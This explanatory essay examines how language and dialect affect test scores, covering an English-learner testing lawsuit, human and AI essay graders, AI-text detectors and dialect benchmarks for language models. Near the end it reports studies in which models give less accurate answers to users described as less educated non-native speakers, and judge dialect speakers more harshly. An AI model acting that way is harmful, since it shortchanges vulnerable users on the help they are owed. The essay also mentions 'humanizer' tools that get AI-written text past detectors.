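The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states that took its money to test students in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. States had to include English learners and penalise schools whose results stayed too low. They had to test English learners "in a valid and reliable manner" and give them reasonable accommodations, including, "to the extent practicable", tests in the language and form most likely to show accurately what the students knew. But after three years in American schools, a student had to take the reading test in English, although the district could let an individual student wait up to two more years. In 2015 Congress replaced the act with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept these requirements in nearly the same words.

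The law left unclear how much states had to do to keep students' English from affecting their maths scores. California tested everyone in English, and in 2005 a group of school districts sued. Nine districts took part when the case reached the California Court of Appeal as *Coachella Valley Unified School Dist. v. State of Cal* (2009). They argued that English-only tests were not valid for English learners and that their schools were penalised unfairly as a result. They wanted tests in Spanish for students who could read it or were being taught in it, and tests in simpler English for learners who could not take a test in their own language.

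The trial judge had refused in 2007. The judge made no finding on whether the tests were valid, according to *Update on NCLB Testing Lawsuit*, a notice from Californians Together, an advocacy group for English learners. The appeal court upheld the refusal and also made no finding on the tests' validity.

The districts had asked for a writ of mandate, which compels officials to carry out a duty that leaves them no choice. The California Court of Appeal held that the act described the qualities a test must have but left each state to decide how to achieve them. Deciding whether the tests were valid, the court reasoned, would have made it an "official second-guesser" of the state board of education. It would overturn the board's policy only if the board had acted arbitrarily, unfairly or without any evidence.

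The districts also argued that California was measuring what students knew *in English*, when the act required it to measure what they knew in any language. The court disagreed, finding that the act allowed tests in other languages but didn't require them, and that it didn't oblige states to measure academic content "independent of language". California could therefore test all its students in English.

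The court then looked at how the board had reached its decision. A panel of experts had met for two days in 2002 and advised against tests in other languages, for these reasons:

- About 90% of learners were taking their lessons in English, so the panel thought that testing them in another language would not make their scores more accurate.
- Learners spoke at least 40 languages, and the panel saw no justification for helping some groups and not others.
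- A translated question might differ in meaning or difficulty from the original.
- Proposition 227, which California voters had passed in 1998, required schools to teach mainly in English, and tests in other languages might send a conflicting message.

The court also noted that ETS, which developed the tests, told its staff to use the simplest language "consistent with valid measurement". This sensible rule would settle much of the dispute over academic language if test writers always managed to follow it. But the court was considering whether the board had acted reasonably, and the instruction doesn't show that the finished questions were free of needless difficulty.

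The panel's first reason is a good one for students who had learned maths in English, since they might not know its vocabulary in Spanish. But 10% of California's nearly 1.6 million learners at the time, or about 160,000 students, hadn't learned maths in English. The second reason implies that helping nobody is fairer than helping only the Spanish speakers, who made up more than 80% of learners. The last is now much weaker, because voters repealed the English-only teaching requirement in 2016.

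Federal auditors found that in 2003–04 only 2% of learners had used any of the accommodations that California chose instead, and they urged the state to develop tests in the main languages its learners spoke. The California Court of Appeal replied that use would probably grow, and that the case was not about how schools carried out the policy.

Justice Rivera agreed with the result but wrote that an order against the state "might well have been in order" if the court had read the act as requiring tests, wherever feasible, to be valid regardless of students' English. The outcome therefore depended on the second premise of the argument about unfairness. Because the court let California treat English as part of the construct, the districts could no longer object that the tests measured it.

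A state's legal right to choose what its tests measure doesn't make the scores suitable for every purpose. A maths score that depends on English is a poor guide to how well a school teaches maths, especially if many of its students arrived last year. Yet No Child Left Behind penalised schools on the basis of such scores.

Whether a language penalty is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure and how the score will be used. Suppose a student writes a geography essay that correctly explains why a river floods but contains several verbs like "she don't". Taking off marks for the verbs is unfair if her teacher wants to know whether she understands rivers, but reasonable if the local council is choosing someone to write its public flood notices in Standard English. A single mark can't serve both purposes well, but the teacher could give one mark for geography and another for Standard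 English.

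## Do graders mark people down for non-standard or non-native writing?

A teacher who gives one mark for geography and another for Standard English has to keep the English mark from influencing the geography mark. Even on a test of written English, where errors should lower the mark, a grader may take off more for some writers' errors than for others'. Researchers can check this by putting different errors in copies of one essay and sending the copies to different graders.

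### One essay, three kinds of error

Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, studied this question using a real exam. From 1971, students at Georgia's public universities had to pass a one-hour essay test to continue their studies. Critics called it a way of keeping Black students out. In 1974, 37% of students at the state's three mostly Black colleges passed, compared with 71% across the university system.

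Johnson and VanBrackle took an old essay that had failed, one that had passed and one that had passed with a high mark. They corrected the surface errors, made three copies of each and put eight new errors into every copy. One copy of each essay had features of African American English, such as "hisself" and "It important". Another had errors typical of second-language writers, such as missing articles and odd word order. The third had errors typical of people who write Standard English, such as misspellings and comma splices.

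The exam's administrator mixed the nine copies in with the real scripts, so the raters didn't know they were in a study. The final data set had 358 ratings. The table shows how many times higher the odds of failing (fails divided by passes) were for the copy with African American English than for the other two.

| Original essay | Compared with second-language errors | Compared with Standard English errors |
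|---|---|---|
| Failed | 4.2 | about 2.1 |
| Passed | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| High pass | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The 2.1 is our calculation from other ratios in the paper. Johnson and VanBrackle report the other five as statistically significant.

The odds ratio of 6.1 compares the odds of failing, not the probability, although the paper describes failure as six times as likely. If 30% of raters failed the copy with Standard English errors (an invented figure), its odds of failing would be 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 6.1 gives a failure rate of about 72% for the other copy, which is still a large difference between two essays with the same content.

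Eight errors of one kind may be easier to notice than eight of another, though. In the best essay, the African American English copy has "There be many reasons", while the Standard English copy has a misplaced semicolon and "heathy" for "healthy". Johnson and VanBrackle reply that the number of errors and raters makes this explanation unlikely, but extra raters don't rule it out if nearly all of them notice verbs more than punctuation. The comparison with second-language errors is more convincing, because many of those are also grammatical errors.

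The paper also describes the raters as lenient towards second-language errors, which is true only in comparison with African American English. Dividing one column of the table by the other shows that, compared with Standard English errors, second-language errors roughly halved the odds of failing for the weakest essay and doubled them for the best. Nobody graded a copy without errors, so we can't tell how much any of the errors lowered the grades in absolute terms.

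Johnson and VanBrackle suspect either that raters excuse learners' errors but see a native speaker's dialect as carelessness, or that raters have absorbed an old prejudice against the dialect. The first explanation fits an earlier experiment they describe, in which Rubin and Williams-James found that raters were more lenient when they believed the writer was Asian than when they believed the writer was northern European. But other studies in their review found that graders were harsher on second-language errors.

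### How an engine learns to grade

A scoring engine is a program that predicts the mark a human would give. In a simple engine, the program measures features of each essay, such as its length and the number of grammatical errors. The developers then fit a formula to essays that people have already graded:

mark = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature. The developers choose the weights, w, that bring the formula's marks as close as possible to the raters'. Suppose the raters are supposed to grade only the argument, but they take off a tenth of a mark for every verb like "she walk". The weight for missing verb endings will then be about −0.1, even though nobody chose that value.

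Newer essay-scoring engines are language models that learn their own features, so developers can't simply remove a feature that causes problems. These models may also pick up a writer's background without being told it. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, found evidence that the internal states of one such model contained information about the writers' demographic groups.

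Developers usually test a scoring engine by how well it agrees with human raters, so the test can't detect a bias the engine has learned from them. Suppose a fluent writer and an English learner each write an essay that deserves a 4, but human raters take half a mark off the learner's because of its English. An engine that gives the fluent writer 4 and the learner 3.5 would agree with the raters exactly.

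| | Fluent writer | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mark deserved | 4 | 4 |
| Human raters | 4 | 3.5 |
| Engine that copies the raters | 4 | 3.5 |
| Engine without the bias | 4 | 4 |

Suppose human raters give a learner's essay 3.5 when it deserves 4. A scoring engine that copies the raters would agree with them perfectly, while an unbiased engine would seem to favour learners by half a mark. Comparing only writers with the same human mark doesn't help, because this learner would be matched with a fluent writer whose essay does deserve 3.5. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis has the same weakness when language has already lowered the scores that researchers use for matching.

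ETS, which runs the TOEFL test of English and the GRE for graduate admissions, has checked its e-rater essay-scoring engine against human raters. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared their marks by gender, ethnicity and country. On an older version of the GRE, e-rater's average marks differed notably from the human ones for some demographic groups. These differences didn't harm test-takers, because ETS used e-rater there only to check the human marks and limited how far the two could differ. This safeguard works well if the human marks are fair, but when the engine and the human raters disagree about a group, the comparison doesn't show which of them is biased.

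The same problem limits a reassuring result from California. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT, an early language model, on human marks for 21 written-answer questions from the state's eighth-grade science test. On the questions with the most answers, English learners typically averaged 0.54 marks out of 2 below other students, whether people or the model graded them. Guo and colleagues say this should ease "unnecessary fears of AI bias". The result shows that the model added almost nothing to the gap, but not whether the human raters had already marked learners down for their English. Guo and colleagues also cite a study by Wilson and Huang in which a system for scoring writing had no bias of its own against learners but reproduced the human raters' bias.

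A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. For questions with only about 200 answers from learners, Guo and colleagues also trained an engine on those answers alone. The gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.14, but the engine gave the right mark only 54% of the time, compared with 76% for an engine trained on the usual mix of students. The learner-only engine was probably worse at telling good answers from bad ones, whoever wrote them.

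### Language models and learners' essays

A teacher can now skip the training and ask a chatbot for a mark. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. About a tenth of the students were not native speakers of English. In a separate session, the researchers asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's language background.

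When GPT-4o correctly guessed writers' language background, its marks for non-native speakers were further from the human marks than its marks for native speakers. Language background accounted for about 9% of the variation in these errors, even after Yang and colleagues controlled for the human mark. Their regression implies that the average error differed between the two groups by about 0.4 of a mark on a six-point scale. They don't make clear whether GPT-4o marked the non-native writers too low or too high. When its guess was wrong or inconclusive, its errors did not differ significantly between the two groups overall.

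Yang and colleagues stress the link between recognising non-native writers and misgrading them, but the recognition doesn't necessarily cause the misgrading. The essays that GPT-4o recognised as non-native probably had the most obvious signs of learner English, and such essays may be harder to grade anyway.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared how a language model grades non-native writers with different first languages. Gayed trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, on 480 essays that people had graded, then had it grade 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The human marks were available only as bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

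The model put 78% of the essays in the same band as the human raters did. Among the essays that the human raters put in the high band, the model agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. In every band, it gave higher average marks to speakers of four European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Some of this may be fair. Each band spans a whole mark, and 43% of the European speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian speakers'. The European speakers' essays may therefore have been nearer the top of each band. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that each region's human marks followed a bell curve before ETS sorted them into bands.

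| Human band | Gap in the model's marks | Gap we would expect from the width of the bands |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.1 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.2 |

On this rough estimate, the bands could explain most of the gap among the best essays but not much of it elsewhere. Random error in the human marks would explain a little more, because a middling mark is more likely to be too low by chance when the essay comes from a generally stronger group. Some difference between the model and the human raters probably remains, which could mean that the model is too harsh on East Asian speakers, too generous to European ones, or fairer than the raters.

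Gayed found no sign that the model favoured writers whose first languages were most common in its training data. Its 480 training essays included similar numbers by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), but it marked Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher.

### When only the content should count

TOEFL tests English, so a grader can reasonably mark a TOEFL essay down for its language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they shouldn't. The researchers wrote 60 answers in standard academic English: 20 in maths, 20 in programming and 20 short argumentative essays. They rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. They told two models to grade only the content, out of 10,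 and not to penalise non-standard English.

| Average marks lost on essays | Llama 3.3 (Meta) | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, with Qwen taking off 0.40 of a mark for non-native phrasing in maths. It makes sense that there were few significant differences, because a grader can easily check "2x is becoming 8" against the right answer but has to use judgement to mark an argument. This difference also makes the essay results less certain. Rewording a sentence about algebra doesn't change the algebra, but rewriting an essay as casual chat may make it less precise, and a fair grader could take off marks for that.

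Real students' answers aren't artificial in this way, but they are harder to compare. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 answers by German ninth-graders to a physics question. The students had to explain why an astronaut who has lost radio contact with another can't hear the other shouting until their helmets touch. (Sound can't cross empty space, but it can pass through the helmets.) An expert in physics education scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its physics and from 0 to 4 for its language, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

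Feser and Tschisgale compared the physics scores with those from nine trained scoring engines and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. All eleven were more likely to underrate an answer's physics when its language was weaker, although the link was statistically significant for only five. For answers with the same physics score, each point lost on language multiplied the odds of an underestimate by between 1.3 and 3.9.

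Agreement with the expert ranged from 67% to 78%, but this is a poor measure of the bias. GPT-4.1 was near the middle of that range, but when it disagreed with the expert, it was usually too harsh. It underrated 23% of the answers and overrated 4.5%.

This study was in German and used a single question. Its language score also covered how precisely students used scientific vocabulary and how clearly they connected their ideas, both of which can be part of the physics. An expert who gave a vague answer full marks may have read more into it than the student wrote. Even so, the result matches the experiment with rewritten essays, and Feser and Tschisgale point out that earlier research found the same bias in physics teachers. Having a teacher check the machine's marks may therefore not remove the bias.

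The language models in these grading studies all came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may grade differently.

### Judging the writer by the dialect

Johnson and VanBrackle's raters may have been reacting to the kind of person they imagined had written the essay, and language models can do something similar. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death.

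When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the models' answers were much more favourable. Human feedback had trained the models to avoid openly racist statements without removing the prejudice about dialect, so a developer who checks a model only by asking it about different groups could miss that prejudice. The experiments didn't involve school marking, but a grader that associates a dialect with low-status work might well expect less of an essay written in it.

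A newer paper, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), measures a milder preference. Researchers gave six models the words "But I ain't doing no dishes" from a real tweet. Five gave a higher probability to the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room", although the second fits the dialect better. Some of that preference may only reflect the larger share of Standard English in the models' training data. The test doesn't measure whether current models still judge the person who wrote the tweet more negatively.

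### Taking a person's writing for a machine's

Many schools and journals also check writing with detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. If a detector wrongly flags a student's work, the student can lose far more than a few marks.

Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second word given the first, and so on for n words. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing has low perplexity. But a learner with a small vocabulary also tends to use likely words, such as "very good" where a fluent writer might put "superb".

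In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues also changed the vocabulary in an experiment reported in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When it simplified the words in the American essays, the detectors flagged more. This is good evidence that plain vocabulary was part of the problem.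 The first result also means that learners could use AI to avoid being flagged.

Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, ran its own test. In *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, the company's David Adamson objects that the 91 essays were all under 150 words, too short for Turnitin's detector to accept. He tested up to 2,000 texts for each combination of length and language background. For texts of at least 300 words, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% in both groups, with no significant difference. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger, and error rates were well above the company's 1% target.

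That is much better than 61%, although it comes from a company's test of its own product. With 2,000 texts in each group, the test could also by chance miss a difference of about half a percentage point between them, so non-native writers might still be falsely accused one and a half times as often as native writers.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) later tested whether more native-like English protects a writer from being wrongly flagged by AI detectors. They used manuscripts by non-native academics, before and after native speakers had edited them. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three, supplied 135,389 pairs. The table covers pairs from 2018 to 2022, when AI is unlikely to have written any of the text, and shows the share that some of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged.

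| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing made MAGE less likely to mistake the writers' work for AI text but made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to, so the detectors weren't simply mistaking non-native English for AI. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results don't show which group each detector misjudges more often. A small gap between groups wouldn't be enough to make a detector fair, because a detector that flags everyone's writing as AI, as Log-rank does, has no gap at all.

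Commercial detectors now seem to make few mistakes with text that people wrote unaided. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false accusation rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only essays labelled entirely "AI" are counted. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raises its rate about tenfold. These rates are for all applicants together, and they can be low even if the rate for a small group is high. If 5% of applicants were non-native writers and a detector wrongly flagged a tenth of them but nobody else, its overall rate would be only 0.5%.

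The greater risk for non-native writers may now come from using AI to correct or translate their own work. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) describes a study of letters to a dermatology journal in which detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After ChatGPT had polished the letters to make them more readable, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them as AI-written. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), who worked on the study, say in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that this happened whatever the authors' language background. Du and Koga had already objected that the study treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, although many of them grew up or trained in non-English environments.

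The choice of editing tool also affects AI-detection scores, in ways a writer can't know in advance. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero assigned an average AI probability of 56% to abstracts improved by Google's Gemini, but only 20% to those improved by ChatGPT.

AI detectors burden second-language writers more, even if they treat AI-polished text the same way whoever wrote it, because these writers have more reason to ask for help. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. When the researchers ran AI-rewritten text through a "humanizer" to disguise it, more than 96% of it got past both detectors. A learner who uses AI only to fix her grammar may therefore be more likely to be accused than a classmate who has AI write the whole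 essay and then disguises it.

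## Do language models do worse when the question is not in Standard English?

Benchmark questions are mostly in Standard English, so a language model's score of 90% may not reflect how well it would do for someone who writes to it in Nigerian English. To find out, researchers rewrite the questions in another variety and give the model both versions. Only the language differs in this paired comparison, so any fall in the score should be the effect of language, the L in the earlier equation.

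Models are convenient to test this way because they can be given the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt. The hard part is writing a second version that sounds natural to speakers of the variety and still means the same thing.

### Rewriting a benchmark

To rewrite questions into another variety of English, researchers rely on grammar rules, a language model or people who speak the variety. These examples are all in African American English, or are attempts at it.

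| Who rewrites | Standard English | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | Which fraction is greater than 2 over 5? | Which fraction greater than 2 over 5? |
| A language model | Which of the following statements about a remote procedure call is true? | Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight? |
| A speaker | drive to the outdoor store | To kick things off, pull up to the outdoor store |

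*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program of the same name that rewrites sentences using grammar rules. The rules cover 189 features from a database in which linguists have recorded the grammar of many varieties of English. The program finds the places in a sentence where a feature could apply. It always makes the change if the feature is obligatory in the variety, and does so 30% of the time if the feature is rare. This method is cheap and works on any benchmark, but it leaves the vocabulary almost unchanged.

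Speakers checked 92 of the rules and judged each one right more than 80% of the time. They accepted whole questions less often, because several rules act on each question. They accepted only 66.1% of the questions converted into Indian English, which is about what we would expect if each question contained eight changes and each change had a 95% chance of being right (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Only one speaker checked the urban African American English, and Ziems and colleagues list nobody for Singaporean English.

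Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, paid thirteen speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, logic, maths and planning. Other speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no essential information was missing. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, is probably the closest of the three to what people write, but it covers a single variety and only one person rewrote each question.

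A language model can change vocabulary as well as grammar at very little cost, but it can also change the meaning, as "hold weight" does.

### Small losses that look large

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert the questions in three benchmarks into six varieties of English, leaving the answer choices and reading passages in Standard English. The benchmarks were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google; SciQ, which has science exam questions; and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all fairly small models.

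This table shows how many percentage points the three models lost on average, counting all the questions.

| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Appalachian English | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Southern English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| African American English | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Indian English | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Singaporean English | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

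The losses are mostly small, but Pan and colleagues report a reduction of "up to" 20% in their abstract. That figure comes from a second calculation, which includes only the questions a model answered correctly in Standard English. They prefer it because the model has shown it can answer these questions. By this calculation, the models score between 5 and 17 points lower on BoolQ and between 8 and 22 points lower on MMLU when the questions are in African American or Singaporean English.

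Keeping only these questions inflates the loss. A question that the model got right the first time can stay right or become wrong, but it cannot improve. The calculation therefore counts every answer that got worse and none that got better:

drop among kept questions = answers lost / answers right at first

net change = (answers gained − answers lost) / all questions

We can work out roughly how many answers went each way on MMLU in Singaporean English from the published percentages.

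| | Gemma-2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in Standard English, of 11,672 | 3,974 | 7,150 | 8,344 |
| Right answers that became wrong | about 850 | about 720 | about 930 |
| Wrong answers that became right | about 850 | about 390 | about 610 |
| Net change, in points | 0.0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Drop among kept questions, in points | 21.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

Gemma-2B did exactly as well in Singaporean English as in Standard English, but the second calculation gives it the largest drop. MMLU questions have four choices, so guessing would get 25% right, and Gemma-2B got 34%. Many of its right answers must have been close to guesses. Any rewording, even one in Standard English, would change some of these answers. Newly reclassified students' scores can drop for the same reason.

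The paper's main table is also flawed because it compares each model's Standard English score on all the questions with its dialect score on only those that the program changed. GPT-4o-mini seems to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, although that variety differs little from Standard English. But the program changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 questions, and these were harder even in Standard English. On those questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell 1.1 points, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

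Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Using "it" for "there", as in "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?", lowered scores by 3.1 points on the questions where the rule applied. Replacing "you" with "y'all" lowered them by 1.3 points, and leaving out "is" before a noun phrase by 1.0. They conclude that each of these three rules can account for most of the loss in the American varieties that use it, on questions where it applies. That analysis again keeps only the questions first answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were close to guesses, and the first change to a question's wording may be enough to turn most of them wrong. Any single rule would then look responsible for nearly all of the loss.

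### Rewriting by a language model

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses on the same benchmark. They had a language model rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions in African American English, then tested seven models.

| | GPT-4 Turbo, Standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, African American English | Average loss, seven models |
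|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 4 points |

GPT-4 Turbo lost about 11 points on Zhou and colleagues' version of MMLU, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, lost only about 2 on the grammar-rule version of African American English. The two models may differ in how well they handle dialect, but the method of rewriting probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues' version changes vocabulary as well as grammar, including in the answer choices. In the question about remote procedure calls, which let one program run a procedure elsewhere, an answer choice mentions procedures in "a different language", meaning a programming language. The rewrite changes this to "a foreign language". A speaker of African American English could know the subject well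 and still be unsure what the rewritten question meant.

Zhou and colleagues tested for this kind of damage. They had GPT-4 Turbo translate 100 of the rewritten questions back into Standard English. The model and two people then compared the translations with the originals and found no difference in meaning for 93.7%. But if the answers to the other 6.3% all changed from right to wrong, that would account for more than half of the loss on MMLU. The check may also miss some damage, because a model can use patterns common in exam questions to repair a garbled one while translating it.

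Another of their experiments suggests that most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy was not due to missing information. When they prompted the model to act as an experienced teacher and treat every variety as valid, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8% in African American English, but only from 82.5% to 83.6% in Standard English. A prompt cannot restore information that a question has lost, so the model must have been able to answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

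The models' explanations changed as well. Zhou and colleagues asked for every explanation in Standard English and measured how easy it was to read with the Flesch formula:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

All seven models wrote simpler explanations for the African American English questions than for the Standard English ones. GPT-4's readability score, where higher means easier text, rose from 40.5 to 48.5, about the same increase as using one fewer syllable in every ten words would produce. Across the models, the explanations for African American English questions also had more positive and social words and fewer expressions of certainty.

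Zhou and colleagues see the simpler explanations as a possible sign of bias, since they may leave out some of the substance, but they may also be better explanations. The rewritten questions were more casual than the originals, so the models may have been matching their tone, and might have done the same for a casual question in Standard English.

### Rewriting by speakers

ReDial avoids some of these problems, and the models still did worse. In late 2024, Lin and colleagues gave the models the questions without further advice. Average accuracy across all the models fell from 59.7% in Standard English to 52.9% in African American English.

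| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |

One type of question accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss. These questions list the steps of a project, such as a first fishing trip, and ask for the shortest time needed to finish it. GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When prompted to reason step by step, it got 66.2% of the rewritten versions right, so it could evidently read most of them. On school maths, its accuracy hardly changed (93.3% and 93.0%). OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, lost only 2.6 points overall.

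Some of the drop in scores comes from instructions about the form of the answer, which the speakers also rewrote. In the programming tasks, an automatic checker runs the model's code and requires the function to have a particular name. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general description and missed that "python_function" was the name. A working program with the wrong function name would fail the check. GPT-4o misunderstood the user's English, but that is weak evidence of whether it can program.

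In at least one case, the rewriting changed the problem. In the rewritten version, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie". The intended meaning was evidently that he sold 15 boxes on Sunday. GPT-4o took Sunday's sales to be 15 boxes more than Saturday's, which Lin and colleagues treat as a reasoning error. But that is what the rewritten wording means, even though it contradicts the stated difference of 4 boxes. Rewriting can also make a question easier. In a programming task that gives sample results, the speaker added a sentence explaining why the first result is "False".

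### Unfamiliar English or unnatural English?

Models learn mostly from Standard English, so they may have more trouble reading other varieties. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict that some AI detectors use, supports this. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, ReDial's questions had an average perplexity of 9.4 in Standard English and 17.5 in African American English.

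A training experiment gives better evidence. RoBERTa, an early language model, scored 81.8 on a reading test in Standard English and 68.8 when Ziems and colleagues used a program to convert the questions into Singaporean English. After they trained it on questions converted in the same way, it scored 80.2. The converted questions must have kept nearly all the information RoBERTa needed, so changed meaning cannot explain most of the original drop in its score. But RoBERTa learned to read the output of one program, which may not be the same as learning to read what Singaporeans write.

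*DiaLLM* (2026) studied small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a collection of English from 18 varieties. It reports that further training on this collection, followed by fine-tuning on tasks, had the most influence on the models' benchmark scores. Later training on preferences changed how the models wrote but barely affected their scores.

Unfamiliar wording doesn't fully explain the lower scores. Lin and colleagues added misspellings to the Standard English questions until the models predicted their wording no better than that of the African American English questions, but the larger models still did worse on the African American English. They also did worse on the speakers' versions than on versions made with grammar rules. One possible reason is that speakers use everyday phrases that the rules don't cover, such as "wrap it up" for "encode". Another is that the speakers made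 more changes, including more mistakes like the one about the pies.

The rules also produce English that nobody would write, which can make the losses look too large. BERT, an early model, scored 77.2 on the reading test in Standard English and 70.8 on the Indian English version produced by the rules. It scored 72.3 on a version from which speakers had removed or corrected the errors, so bad conversion accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent loss. Pan and colleagues give an example that would probably strike speakers as odd: "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval for a population proportion." Exam questions address one person, while "y'all" normally means several. GPT-4o-mini answered the original question correctly and the converted one wrongly.

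### The same question from a different person

A model might also interpret the question correctly but answer differently because of what the language suggests about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by keeping the question in Standard English and putting a short biography of the user before it. One biography describes Alexei, who comes from a small village in Russia, had little schooling and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?", and another describes a Harvard-educated neuroscientist.

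On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, all three models tested did worse when the biography described a non-native speaker. A further experiment varied country and education separately. This table shows its results on SciQ, the science benchmark that Pan and colleagues also used.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
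| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus lost 26 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian, but hardly any when the Iranian was highly educated. Being foreign made little difference unless the user also seemed uneducated. Comparing scores with and without a biography can mislead, however. Llama 3 did badly with every biography, including the highly educated American's, possibly because the extra text distracted it.

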